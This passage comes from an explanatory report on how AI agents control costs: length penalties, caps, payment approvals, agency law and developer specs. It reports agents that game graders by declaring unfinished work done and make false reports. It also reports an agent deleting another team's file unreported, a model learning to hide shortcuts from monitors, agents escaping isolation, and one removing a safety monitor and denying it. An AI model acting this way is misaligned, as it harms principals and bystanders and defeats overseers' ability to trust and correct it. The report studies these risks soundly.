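At the $20 per million output tokens used in earlier examples, reasoning adds 3 cents to the cost of an easy question and 23 cents to the cost of a hard one. Each additional correct answer therefore costs $1.44 on the easy questions and 69 cents on the hard ones. Tokens from such a small model cost much less in practice, so the reasoning is even better value.

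Aggarwal and colleagues also tested six published variants of existing models, all designed to reason less. Five were less accurate than the originals on the hard questions. Accuracy fell most with L1, the method that trains a model to reason for a requested length. L1 cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 45% on easy questions and barely affected accuracy. On hard questions, it cut tokens by 65%, and accuracy fell from 47.7% to 34.6%. This saved 18 cents per hard question, which is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth less than $1.37.

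The exception was AdaptThink, which trains a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly. It cut reasoning by 82% on easy questions and tokens by only 13% on hard ones, where accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points. So a developer can train a model to cut reasoning mostly where doing so doesn't hurt accuracy, although AdaptThink's saving was only 37% on non-mathematical questions. Simply telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their reasoning on easy questions by 23% without reducing accuracy, but it reduced accuracy on hard questions by 1.1 points.

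A badly chosen penalty does much more damage. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test in which a 1-billion-parameter model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 points for each token. After 50 training steps, its average answer to grade-school math problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average score still rose, from about 0.15 to 0.21. Because a correct answer earned only as much as 200 tokens lost, the model learned to serve a principal who would pay no more than 0.4 cents for one, at $20 per million tokens.

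Length alone doesn't show whether a model has thought enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Wang and others (not the team behind OTC) that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and contained 418% more switches between lines of thought. The models kept abandoning ideas before working them out. Hard problems probably account for some of this, because they produce both long answers and wrong ones. Still, a penalty on length gives a model no particular reason to finish a promising idea before trying the next.

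### Skipping checks and lookups

There is less direct evidence that agents skip tests to save resources. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and subtracted a small amount from its reward for each character it wrote. In one example, the model wrote that the answer could be negative, but its program started searching for the largest value from zero and failed seven of ten test cases. Working through one case with a negative answer would have exposed the fault. But Parekh and Goyal chose this example for its contrast. Over all 131 test problems, the penalized model solved 30, compared with 28 for a model trained without the penalty.

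The evidence on lookups is stronger. Ye and colleagues' version of OTC, which penalized searches, produced a model that almost never searched. Avoiding searches to that degree makes little sense at current prices. A search costs one cent, and reading 5,000 tokens of results costs two more. If the search raises accuracy by 35 percentage points, as it did for the small model that Ding and colleagues tested, it pays for itself whenever a correct answer is worth more than about 9 cents.

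An agent that doesn't look something up can at least admit that it doesn't know. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that the accompanying text could not answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model acknowledged this 51.0% of the time before L1 training and 34.6% afterward. Qwen3-8B improved slightly, from 75.8% to 79.0%, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 68.8% to 58.8%.

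L1 trains on mathematics and doesn't penalize refusals, so the model's other habits may have weakened because the training didn't cover them, rather than because its reasoning got shorter. Results from Zeng and colleagues' own method support this explanation. That method also rewards shorter reasoning, but it includes trustworthy behavior in the training objective. It shortened reasoning by 19.3%, and Qwen3-8B still refused 65.0% of harmful requests. On two other models, refusals increased. Developers who train agents to limit costs therefore need to test more than accuracy and token use, and to include in the training any other behavior they want to keep.

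### Unfinished work and uncounted costs

If the grader can't tell finished work from unfinished work, an agent can minimize costs by declaring a task complete without finishing it. Agents sometimes do this even without pressure to save. In *Agent in a Bottle*, an agent processed 49 of several million items and declared itself done with nearly all its tokens left. A cost penalty would give it another reason to stop there.

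How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures cheating on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The tests don't vary the pressure to limit costs, so they can't show whether that pressure makes cheating more common. But they suggest that training agents with rewards doesn't inevitably lead to false reports.

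One of Gray Swan's scenarios shows how an agent can meet its target in a way that harms someone else. The agent was asked to free up space in a build cache, a store of ready-made software components, shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The loss would appear in a different team's figures from the saving.

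The principal may also bear the uncounted cost. The bookshop's agent saves one cent by leaving out a 500-token explanation, but the omission costs $5 if the shopkeeper then spends five minutes working out what the agent changed. A hurried repair may also lead to another repair next month, which is billed separately.

Developers could include these costs in the penalty. It is easy to penalize an agent for each question it asks or file it deletes, but harder to penalize it for repairs needed later, because a training run may end weeks before anyone discovers the fault. Developers could train agents on old software projects whose later faults are already known, but that would cover only the kinds of damage someone had recorded.

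### What is left for overseers to read

People and monitoring programs read a model's written reasoning to find out why it acted as it did, and pressure to write less could leave them with less evidence. The clearest warning is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), though it doesn't concern cost. The report describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well.

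Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so a monitor that searched for them would have reported an improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

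In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The comparison with thrift is only an analogy, because a length penalty penalizes an admission no more than any other sentence of the same length, and so gives the model no special reason to hide a shortcut. But admitting a shortcut rarely helps a model reach the right answer, so the admission is easy to drop. Mellum2's penalty on words such as "wait" and "hmm" is closer to Google's case because it targets expressions of doubt, which a model could learn to avoid without becoming more certain.

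Parekh and Goyal's experiment is a more direct test of a length penalty. They measured padding, meaning reasoning that continues after the model could already give the correct answer. The penalty made the reasoning 8% shorter, but the share of answers that their detector classed as padded rose from 26.7% to 37.4%. The margins of error overlap, and there was almost no difference when a separate model compared pairs of answers. So the penalty may not have increased padding, but it doesn't seem to have removed it.

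This still doesn't show whether overseers would miss more misconduct. To find out, researchers could tempt models trained with and without a length penalty to misbehave, and count how many cases a monitor catches by reading their reasoning. Shorter reasoning might even help overseers, since a person is more likely to read two pages than twenty.

### Comparing the two errors in money

A wasted run costs its tokens and whatever the agent bought, but an unchecked mistake can keep costing money until somebody notices it. Suppose a thriftier agent saves $2 per run but is two percentage points more likely to make a mistake. It saves money overall only if the average mistake costs less than $100.

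| What follows a mistake | Cost of the mistake | Average effect of thrift per run |
|---|---|---|
| A test catches it and the agent runs again | $5 | $1.90 gained |
| The shopkeeper spends an hour fixing it | $60 | $0.80 gained |
| Wrong postage goes unnoticed for three days | $1,500 | $28 lost |
| The agent damages a payment database | $50,000 | $998 lost |

The case for thrift therefore depends less on how hard a task is than on how soon someone will notice a mistake and whether they can undo it. Thrift makes sense for drafting emails, sorting customer messages and writing code that has thorough tests, but it is the wrong choice for making payments, deleting data, security work, medical advice and anything that other people will build on before checking it.

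Limiting purchases carries less risk. For example, smaller servers wouldn't have made the DN42 index worse. The comparison also doesn't excuse runaway loops, since stopping the accounting agent's retries would have been cheaper and safer.

Developers can reduce the conflict by penalizing waste instead of effort. Parekh and Goyal gave no reward for answers that their detector classed as padded. On grade-school mathematics, reasoning became 19% shorter and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0%. On the programming problems, padding fell sharply, but the model solved 24 of 131 instead of 28. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) proposes learning from the shortest correct answers a model already produces, with no separate length penalty. For models that use tools, this could recreate OTC's problem with lucky guesses.

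Another remedy is to let the principal choose how thorough the agent should be. This works well if the same party pays for the tokens and the mistakes. In the bookshop's case, a web agency that charges a flat fee would keep the $2 saved on each run, while the shop would bear the $1,500 loss. The shopkeeper would at least need to know which setting the agency had chosen.

The agent could also state what it left out, such as tests it didn't run or sources it didn't open. A 250-token note costs half a cent. Developers would have to exempt the note from any length penalty, or the agent would have a reason to omit it. The note could still be wrong, since an agent that overlooked a warning won't mention it. But the harness records every tool call, so ordinary software can list the tests that ran and the files the agent opened without relying on the agent's account.

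## Limits enforced outside the model

Every model call and tool call passes through the harness, which can refuse any call that would take a run over its limit. The refusal doesn't depend on what the model has learned. A developer can read the few lines of code that make the check and test them in advance, but nobody can test a trained agent in every situation it will meet.

### Counting before each call

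The harness has to enforce a token or dollar cap before each call, because the provider charges for the call even if it wasn't useful. The harness can measure the prompt and limit the length of the reply, so it can calculate the most the next call could cost. In the earlier example of a 100-turn run, the last turn sends 200,000 tokens. If the cache has expired, the provider charges $1 to process and store them again, and a 10,000-token reply would add 20 cents. With a $5 cap, the harness should refuse the call if the run has already cost more than $3.80.

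A check this strict stops some runs too early, since the same call would usually cost about 10 cents with the cache intact. A looser check based on typical prices would let those runs continue, but a run could then exceed its cap by about a dollar.

When several agents share a budget, the harness also has to set money aside for each call before sending it. Otherwise, 20 agents could each see the last $1 and spend it, for a total of $20. Capping each agent separately doesn't solve this, since a $5 cap on each of the 826 child tasks in the Codex case would still have allowed a bill of $4,130.

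The harness can count only the costs it has data on. A cap on model use would not have counted the cost of the servers the DN42 agent rented. Such a cap could even increase rental costs, by stopping an agent before it has shut down what it rented.

### Bills that arrive late

A spending limit on a cloud account does cover rented servers, but it can act only on the billing data it has, and at AWS that data can lag by up to 24 hours. If the limit is L, the agent spends r per hour and the data arrives d hours late, the bill reaches

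L + r·d

before the limit takes effect. With a $50 limit, servers that cost $20 an hour and a delay of 24 hours, that comes to $530. A $10 limit would still allow $490.

Limiting what the agent may rent avoids the delay. If its account can run at most two servers, each costing 10 cents an hour, the cloud provider can immediately refuse a third, and the two cost at most $4.80 a day.

An account limit also doesn't distinguish between servers. If it shuts everything down, the bookshop could lose its website along with the agent's test server. If it only sends an alert, the servers keep running until someone reads it. Giving the agent a separate account makes an automatic shutdown much safer.

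### Payment limits and approvals

A principal can authorize an agent's purchases up to a maximum amount. The payment service checks the amount before any money moves, but it usually has little information about the purpose of the purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that plans a family vacation within a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorized every payment and every seller delivered what the agent ordered, but the trip is useless to them.

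A person who reviews each order before it goes through could catch an order for the wrong weekend. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants but requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that always has to ask is little more than "a faster checkout button".

A compromise is to require approval only above a certain amount, which the principal might set in a written scope of autonomy with a maximum cost. The right amount depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how many of them the person notices. Suppose 2% of purchases are mistakes that waste the whole price, the shopkeeper notices half of them, and reading a request takes 30 seconds, or 50 cents of the shopkeeper's time. Approval then pays for itself on purchases above

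$0.50 / (0.02 × 0.5) = $50

If the shop sets the approval threshold at $1 instead, the extra requests cost more than they save. The shopkeeper may also start approving requests without reading them, and then even a mistaken order for $5,000 would get through. Branden Jenkins's weekend spending reached $1,000 in much this way, as he approved one suggestion after another.

Some designs require a person's approval based on risk instead of price. *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, describes an open standard that records the terms an agent accepts before a purchase and halts higher-risk choices until a person approves them. A subscription that is hard to cancel could then require approval even if its first payment is small.

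### Who can tell whether a purchase was part of the task

A cheap purchase can also violate the principal's instructions. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes an agent that is told to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and orders it anyway. The retailer has a record of a valid order and the payment service has a record of the charge, but only the agent's provider has the instruction. The retailer may have accepted the order because the user gave the agent general access to the account weeks earlier.

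Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into explicit limits, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchases, and show them to the user for approval. The provider would then sign a record that links the user, the agent and the task. Every request would include a reference number for the task, and the retailer would check the order against the signed limits before accepting it. In the example, the retailer would refuse the order because the limits prohibit purchases.

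Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates signed records of what the user approved and what information each company received. According to Luitel, the protocol doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep these records. Wagman adds that a signature can't prove that the agent understood what the user wanted, and suggests that authorizations also include priorities and conditions, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Even then, the records would show whether the user allowed an expense, but not whether a cheaper product would have done just as well.

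Banks have the same difficulty. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. A New York enforcement attorney argued on the panel that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In the shirt example, that would probably be the provider, which had the instruction and ran the agent. Making providers pay would also give them a reason to train agents to spend carefully, a reason they lack when the principal bears the loss.

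A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), would require large online platforms to admit agents that users have authorized, and would place duties on those agents and their providers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agents would have to follow the user's instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and record their actions in real time. Users could not waive these duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would register providers and could remove those that broke the rules.

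Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an agent that is asked to "book a good hotel in New York" and books one much more expensive than the user expected. This might violate the bill's duty of care, but the bill sets no standard for how much spending is excessive. It also doesn't allocate such losses among the user, the seller, the platform and the provider. The bill would probably not cover a company's coding agent that rents servers, because it concerns consumers' agents on large platforms.

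The June draft of the bill addressed one cost to outsiders. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary by Senator Mark Warner's office, describes agents that check a product's price thousands of times an hour. The draft would let platforms set reasonable limits on such requests and charge the agent's provider for exceeding them. It also directed the FTC to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from an agent's "genuine mistake", but that provision did not mention harm to the user.

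Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. It appears to have gone no further by early December. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The bill also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying what a user delegated. NIST has begun related work, but Luitel notes that its February 2026 draft starts with agents inside organizations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The shirt purchase falls into the part NIST postponed.

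### Planning within the cap

Even a cap that counts every cost can waste money by stopping a run before the agent has delivered anything useful. If the cap stops the bookshop's agent halfway through changing 400 postage rates, the shop has paid for the work and has a mix of old and new rates. A harness can avoid this by reserving some of the budget to finish or undo the work. It can also check in advance whether the agent's plan is likely to fit the budget.

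In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Budget Tracker, built a planner of this kind called INTENT. They tested it on 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and 20 tools randomly priced at 5 to 50 units per call. Even when agents were given the prices in the prompt and shown their spending after every call, GPT-4.1 mini went over budget on 32.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4%, often because they retried calls or explored without making progress.

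INTENT checks each tool call before the agent makes it. A separate model, trained on records of tool use, produces imitation results in which every call succeeds, and the agent continues the task with them. This reveals which calls the agent still plans to make. INTENT then estimates the probability ρ that each call will really give the agent what it needs. An agent that retries until it succeeds makes 1/ρ attempts on average, so a tool with price c costs it about c/ρ. INTENT allows the next call if the agent can afford it and

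γ × Σ (c/ρ) ≤ remaining budget,

where the sum covers all the planned calls. A higher γ makes the rule more cautious.

Suppose γ is 1 and the agent has 50 units left. It plans to run a search that costs 10 units and works half the time, then use a data service that costs 32 and works 80% of the time. The prices add up to 42, but the expected cost is 10/0.5 + 32/0.8 = 60, so INTENT rejects the search and shows the agent the plan and the probabilities. If the agent switches to an equally reliable data service that costs 16, the expected cost falls to 40 and the search can go ahead.

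The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average amount spent on tools.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 19.1%, 102.1 units | 18.1%, 145.8 units |
| Prices and spending shown | 30.9%, 43.4 units | 48.5%, 38.1 units |
| Search that drops any path over budget | 44.9%, 35.2 units | 57.2%, 35.6 units |
| INTENT | 63.8%, 24.9 units | 76.0%, 29.2 units |

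INTENT and the simpler method never exceeded the budget, so INTENT's advantage comes from planning. About 82% of the tasks could be solved within the budget, so GPT-5 nano with INTENT came close to the maximum.

INTENT's budget covers tool fees but not tokens, and its simulations use many tokens. Agents with INTENT used about three times as many tokens in total as agents that only saw their spending. INTENT is therefore better suited to agents that call expensive services than to agents whose main cost is the model itself. The random prices also made the problem easier than real shopping, because cheap tools were on average as good as expensive ones.

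Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, plan the use of a budget without training any model. Their agent answers questions that require several searches and can follow several lines of inquiry. After each step, the same model scores how much progress the step made, and the program adds this to the value V of that line. It then chooses which line to continue at random, giving each a weight of

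V^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget that remains. It calculates the share separately for searches and output tokens and uses the smaller of the two.

If two lines are valued at 0.8 and 0.4, the program picks the better one 67% of the time when the budget is untouched, 94% of the time when a quarter is left, and almost always when a tenth is left. The agent explores more early on and concentrates on its best line as the budget shrinks. If the searches run out or the tokens run low before the agent has an answer, the program makes the model answer from the most promising unfinished line, so that the money already spent still produces an answer.

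Li and colleagues compared this method with taking a majority vote over repeated independent attempts, on four sets of questions. With a limit of five searches, GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8% correctly with the new method and 19.4% with voting. Voting needed 20 searches to reach 33.4%. Qwen3-30B scored 38.6% using the new method with five searches and 29.3% using voting with 20.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using GPT-OSS-20B and a limit of ten searches. Voting scored 26.8%, and exploring several lines at random scored 21.5%. Scoring each step raised the result to 30.9%, and accounting for the remaining budget raised it to 38.8%. Budget information therefore helped when a program used it to direct the search, whereas showing it to an agent has had mixed results.

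The program usually continues until it has used up its budget, even after it has found an answer. On the simplest set of questions, GPT-OSS-20B did no better with a budget of 20 searches than with a budget of ten.

### Why a cap doesn't replace training

Waste of this sort is invisible to a cap, because the agent never goes over the limit. Suppose the bookshop's web agency handles 1,000 repairs a year, each worth $100. Of these, 900 could cost $1 each, but the agent spends $3. The other 100 are hard and really do cost $8. The agency can choose any cap it likes:

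| Cap per repair | 900 simple repairs | 100 hard repairs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | All finished, $1,800 wasted | All finished |
| $5 | All finished, $1,800 wasted | None finished, $500 lost |
| $2 | None finished, $1,800 lost | None finished, $200 lost |

No cap removes the $1,800 of waste without also stopping the repairs. The $5 cap is especially bad because it saves $300 on the hard repairs but loses $10,000 worth of results. A cap stops an expensive run whether or not it is making progress. The agent has to work differently to save the $1,800, and training is one way to achieve that.

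Liu and colleagues argue that a planner outside the model is the better way to limit costs, because tools and prices change after training, a tool's reliability becomes clear only in use, and practicing with paid tools is expensive. These are good reasons not to train an agent on one price list. They count less against training agents to respond to prices and budgets in the prompt, since the agents in the Apple and Oxford study coped with budgets they had not seen before. INTENT also depends on a trained model that someone has to update as tools change, though updating it is cheaper than updating the agent, and it performed well with only a few thousand records.

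### Why training doesn't replace a cap

A trained agent can spend little on almost every run and still fail badly on a rare one. If one run in 100,000 ends in a $50,000 bill, as in the earlier example, a $10 cap on all the agent's spending would cut the average cost of these failures from 50 cents per run to a hundredth of a cent. The developer would probably not discover such a failure beforehand, because a test of 2,000 runs would have only a 2% chance of including one.

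Agents have also sometimes worked around limits. Davis Wright Tremaine recounts that agents OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment in July 2026. A cap therefore protects the principal only if the agent has no permission to change it.

A principal who tells an agent its budget and also enforces a spending cap should set the cap somewhat higher than the budget. With a budget of $8 and a cap of $10, the agent can plan to finish within $8 and still have $2 to complete or undo its last change if the plan goes wrong. If the two figures are the same, the cap can stop the agent in the middle of its work after even a small misjudgment.

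## What an agent owes the people who pay for it

A spending cap limits how large the bill can get, but below the cap the principal still depends on the agent's judgment. People who hire others are in the same position, and economists and courts have worked out much of what they can expect from those they hire.

### The price of using an agent

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling studied managers who own only part of the company they run. Such a manager bears only part of the cost of what he wastes, so he spends more on perks than a sole owner would. One of their examples is a computer larger than the job requires.

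"Theory of the Firm" (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides agency costs, the total cost of using an agent, into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to watch and restrict the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee its own good conduct, for example by having its accounts audited. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

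Suppose the bookshop employs a buyer. The owner spends $40 of her time a month checking his orders, he pays $15 for insurance against his mistakes, and the shop still loses $25 on overpriced stock, for a total of $80. Another $20 of checking would halve the loss but raise the total to $87.50, so the owner is better off accepting the $25 loss. Some of an AI agent's waste is likewise worth tolerating if removing it would cost more.

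Training changes this calculation because a developer pays for it once and it affects every copy of the model. If training costs $10 million and saves an average of five cents on a billion runs, it saves $50 million. But if training instills a habit that wastes five cents per run, it loses $50 million over the same billion runs.

### The duties of a human agent

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006) summarizes the US common law of agency. It isn't binding, but courts often follow it. Its duty of care requires an agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. An agent must also stay within its authority. That authority includes steps the principal never mentioned if they are necessary or incidental to the job and the agent reasonably believes the principal wants them taken. The principal must cover the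 payments the agent makes within that authority.

Suppose the bookshop hires a freelance programmer to correct its postage rates. If she rents a test server for $5, the shop probably owes her $5, even if nobody discussed servers. If she spends $6,531.30 on five very large servers, as the agent trying to index DN42 did, she would struggle to show that she reasonably believed the shop wanted them. The shop could refuse to pay, and she would bear the loss.

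The DN42 agent's charge went straight to its principal's card, and a principal charged this way has to persuade somebody else to return the money. A freelancer who pays her own expenses has to justify them before she is reimbursed. She could cause the same problem if she had the shop's card, but the shop could make a claim against her. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an AI agent owes no legal duties of its own and its principal can't make a claim against it. The principal has to seek the money from the operator or the developer, whose contracts may limit what they owe.

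### Where the comparison fails

In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2025) applies the economics and law of agency to AI. He finds familiar problems: an agent often knows more than its principal about what it is doing, has discretion, may not be loyal, and may delegate to other agents. But he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

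Incentives are the clearest case. The bookshop can promise its buyer a bonus or threaten to dismiss him. Training also uses rewards, but once it ends, the principal has no pay to withhold from the model.

AI agents are in some ways easier to monitor than employees. The harness records every tool call, which is more detail than any employee's expense report contains. But the agent that tried to correct a corrupted accounting record made four calls a second, too fast for anyone to review them as they happened.

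The causes of waste also differ. Jensen and Meckling's manager enjoys his large computer, but the DN42 agent gained nothing from its large servers. To reduce waste, a developer therefore has to correct the agent's bad estimates and habits, and probably doesn't have to overcome a taste for luxury. The companies that sell the tokens are the ones with the self-interest that worried Jensen and Meckling.

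A court that applied the duty of care to AI would also have to decide which other agents to compare an agent with. If agents normally reopen the same files as often as Bai and colleagues found, an agent could waste a good deal and still meet the standard. Kolt wants new legal and technical infrastructure to make agents' conduct more visible and settle who is liable for it.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

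Developers can write similar duties into the documents they use to guide training, without waiting for courts. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires an agent and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects (including time and money spent) are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours.

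OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form software can check, with fields such as the tools allowed, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Before the timer runs out, the agent has to shut down any servers it has rented.

OpenAI is stricter than the common law about unauthorized spending. Suppose the freelance programmer notices that the shop's web address expires at midnight and renews it for $30 without asking. She could usually recover the money under the Restatement, because the payment benefited the shop. An agent that follows the Model Spec has to ask first, even if the owner is asleep and the website goes down. OpenAI accepts such losses to prevent costly surprises. The owner can avoid this loss by including an allowance of up to $50 for emergencies in the scope.

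Within the scope, the agent should minimize side effects and keep each action proportionate to its objective. OpenAI counts purchases and delegation as side effects, and adds that even generating tokens "may technically consume the user's time and money". The agent may not acquire resources or start sub-agents unless its instructions explicitly authorize it, and any sub-agents must stay within the same scope. A Codex agent that turned one request into 826 child tasks without such authorization would have broken this rule.

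If it is unclear how the user wants to balance cost, speed and quality, the agent should settle this when agreeing on the scope, where practical. Otherwise it should make assumptions that are acceptable in every plausible case. If a repair may be worth $20 or $500 to the user, the agent shouldn't start with a $40 investigation, which could cost more than the repair is worth. It could first look for a simple error, such as a misplaced decimal point, then ask before going further.

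### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The change that matters most for costs is that users and developers can now explicitly override the rule on side effects. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that OpenAI moved the control of side effects from the "root" level, where neither group can override rules, to the "user" level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

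The default still applies to a principal who has expressed no wishes about cost, and one who explicitly wants speed at any price can now clearly have it. But developers can override user-level rules too, so a web agency could tell its agent not to worry about keeping expenses in proportion, even when those expenses go to the bookshop's cloud account. The shop would then depend for protection on the rest of the Spec, such as the rules on minimizing harm, and on its contract with the agency.

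OpenAI kept its root-level requirement that models treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even in apparent tests. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation should still treat the credit card as real. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, so an agent with a $50 limit may not have a second agent spend another $50.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists expanded guidance on controlling and communicating side effects among the additions to the Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, describes a rule that the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than silently decide, when an action is expensive. In the Spec's example, an agent handling automatic bill payments checks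 with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. Most of what OpenAI removed was detailed guidance on style, which has little to do with cost.

Both versions describe aims, and OpenAI acknowledges in each that its models don't yet fully meet them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec. Experiments such as *EcoAgent-Bench* provide better evidence on spending.

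### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic relies less on records and limits. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They make an exception where mistakes would do so much harm that predictability becomes critical. By that reasoning, an agent with access to a payment database needs a fixed limit more than an agent that corrects spelling does.

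According to the constitution, Claude should look beyond the literal request to the principal's "background desiderata", the standards a principal might not mention even when asked about their goals. For example, a user may not want their code rewritten in another programming language. A sensible price is probably another such standard, since a shopkeeper who asks an agent to correct a decimal point wouldn't think to add that the correction shouldn't cost $300.

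Another example in the constitution helps limit the scope of a job. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, Askell and colleagues want it to point them out but not necessarily fix them. Mentioning a second bug costs a fraction of a cent, while fixing it might cost $40 that nobody agreed to spend.

Anthropic also warns that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". If an agent stops at $3 out of caution, the bookshop goes on refunding $500 a day. Anthropic considers the risk of too much caution just as real as the risk of harm, so its guidance doesn't support thrift for its own sake.

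The document gives separate guidance for long autonomous tasks. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It should be more willing to pause just before a destructive action. If it notices that nobody knows a process is still running, or that activity keeps growing around a question already settled, it may bring the work to an orderly close or seek a person's attention. This describes a runaway loop quite well, but an agent has to recognize the loop before it can follow the advice. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behavior may fall short of the document.

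### When the principals disagree

Suppose a web agency that is paid a flat fee can save $2 per repair if its agent skips a check. In the earlier example, where wrong postage goes unnoticed, skipping the check would cost the bookshop $30 on average.

If the agency tells the agent to skip the check and the shopkeeper asks for a thorough job, the Model Spec says the agent should follow the agency, because developers outrank users. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it believes that those who restrict their users too much will lose customers. That works only if users notice the restrictions. A shopkeeper who discovers wrong postage rates three months later may never connect them with the skipped check.

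Askell and colleagues also let operators make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. Operators may limit what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against them. So the agent can skip the check if the agency tells it to, but it shouldn't let the shopkeeper believe that the check ran. Better still, if the agency permits, the agent could offer the check as an extra. If it were priced at $5, the agency would gain $3 and the shop $25.

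An agency that wants to limit its token bill has to tell the agent. If it has given no instruction about cost, the agent has no conflict to resolve and should do the thorough job the shopkeeper requested.

The value a single principal places on time relative to money can also change with the circumstances. Suppose a consultant whose time is worth $300 an hour is waiting for a report. One method costs $4 and takes 40 minutes, and another uses several agents at once, costs $12 and takes ten minutes. The faster method costs $8 more but saves her half an hour, worth $150. If she has gone to bed, it saves her nothing. Asking her a question that takes five minutes to answer would use $25 of her time, so a frugal agent would spend more on computing and ask her fewer questions.

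Limits of $20 and one hour don't help the agent choose between two methods that both fit within them. The agent needs to know how much it may spend to save time, such as up to $1 for each minute saved while its principal is waiting.

Finally, a principal may ask the agent to spare no expense. This makes a good result more valuable, but steps that don't improve the result are still wasteful. Few people mean the phrase literally. Someone who says it about a wedding cake would be shocked by a $50,000 bill, and a human agent is authorized to do only what they reasonably believe the principal wants. The agent could ask once for a figure above which it should check in, then spend smaller sums without asking.

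The agent should also find out who pays for the tokens, because a shopkeeper who asks it to spare no expense may be spending the agency's money. It shouldn't treat one such request as permanent either, since a company that wants no expense spared before a product launch may want to limit spending afterwards. KIberblick reports that, under the revised Spec, a model shouldn't store a wish from one context as a lasting preference unless the user presents it as one.

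### Whether sellers will train for thrift

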